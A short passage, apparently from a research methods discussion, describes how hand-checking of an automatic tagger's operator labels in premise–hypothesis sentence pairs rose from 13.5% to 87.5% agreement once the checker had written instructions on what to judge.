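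Hand-checking can catch such mistakes if the checker knows exactly what to judge. In the first round of Choi's second study, the hand labels matched the tagger's on 13.5% of sentences, because Choi had judged the direction of inference between premise and hypothesis instead of whether the hypothesis contained an operator. With written instructions and a new sample, agreement was 87.5%. For attributions, the instructions would have to cover the edited position and every operator that governs it.
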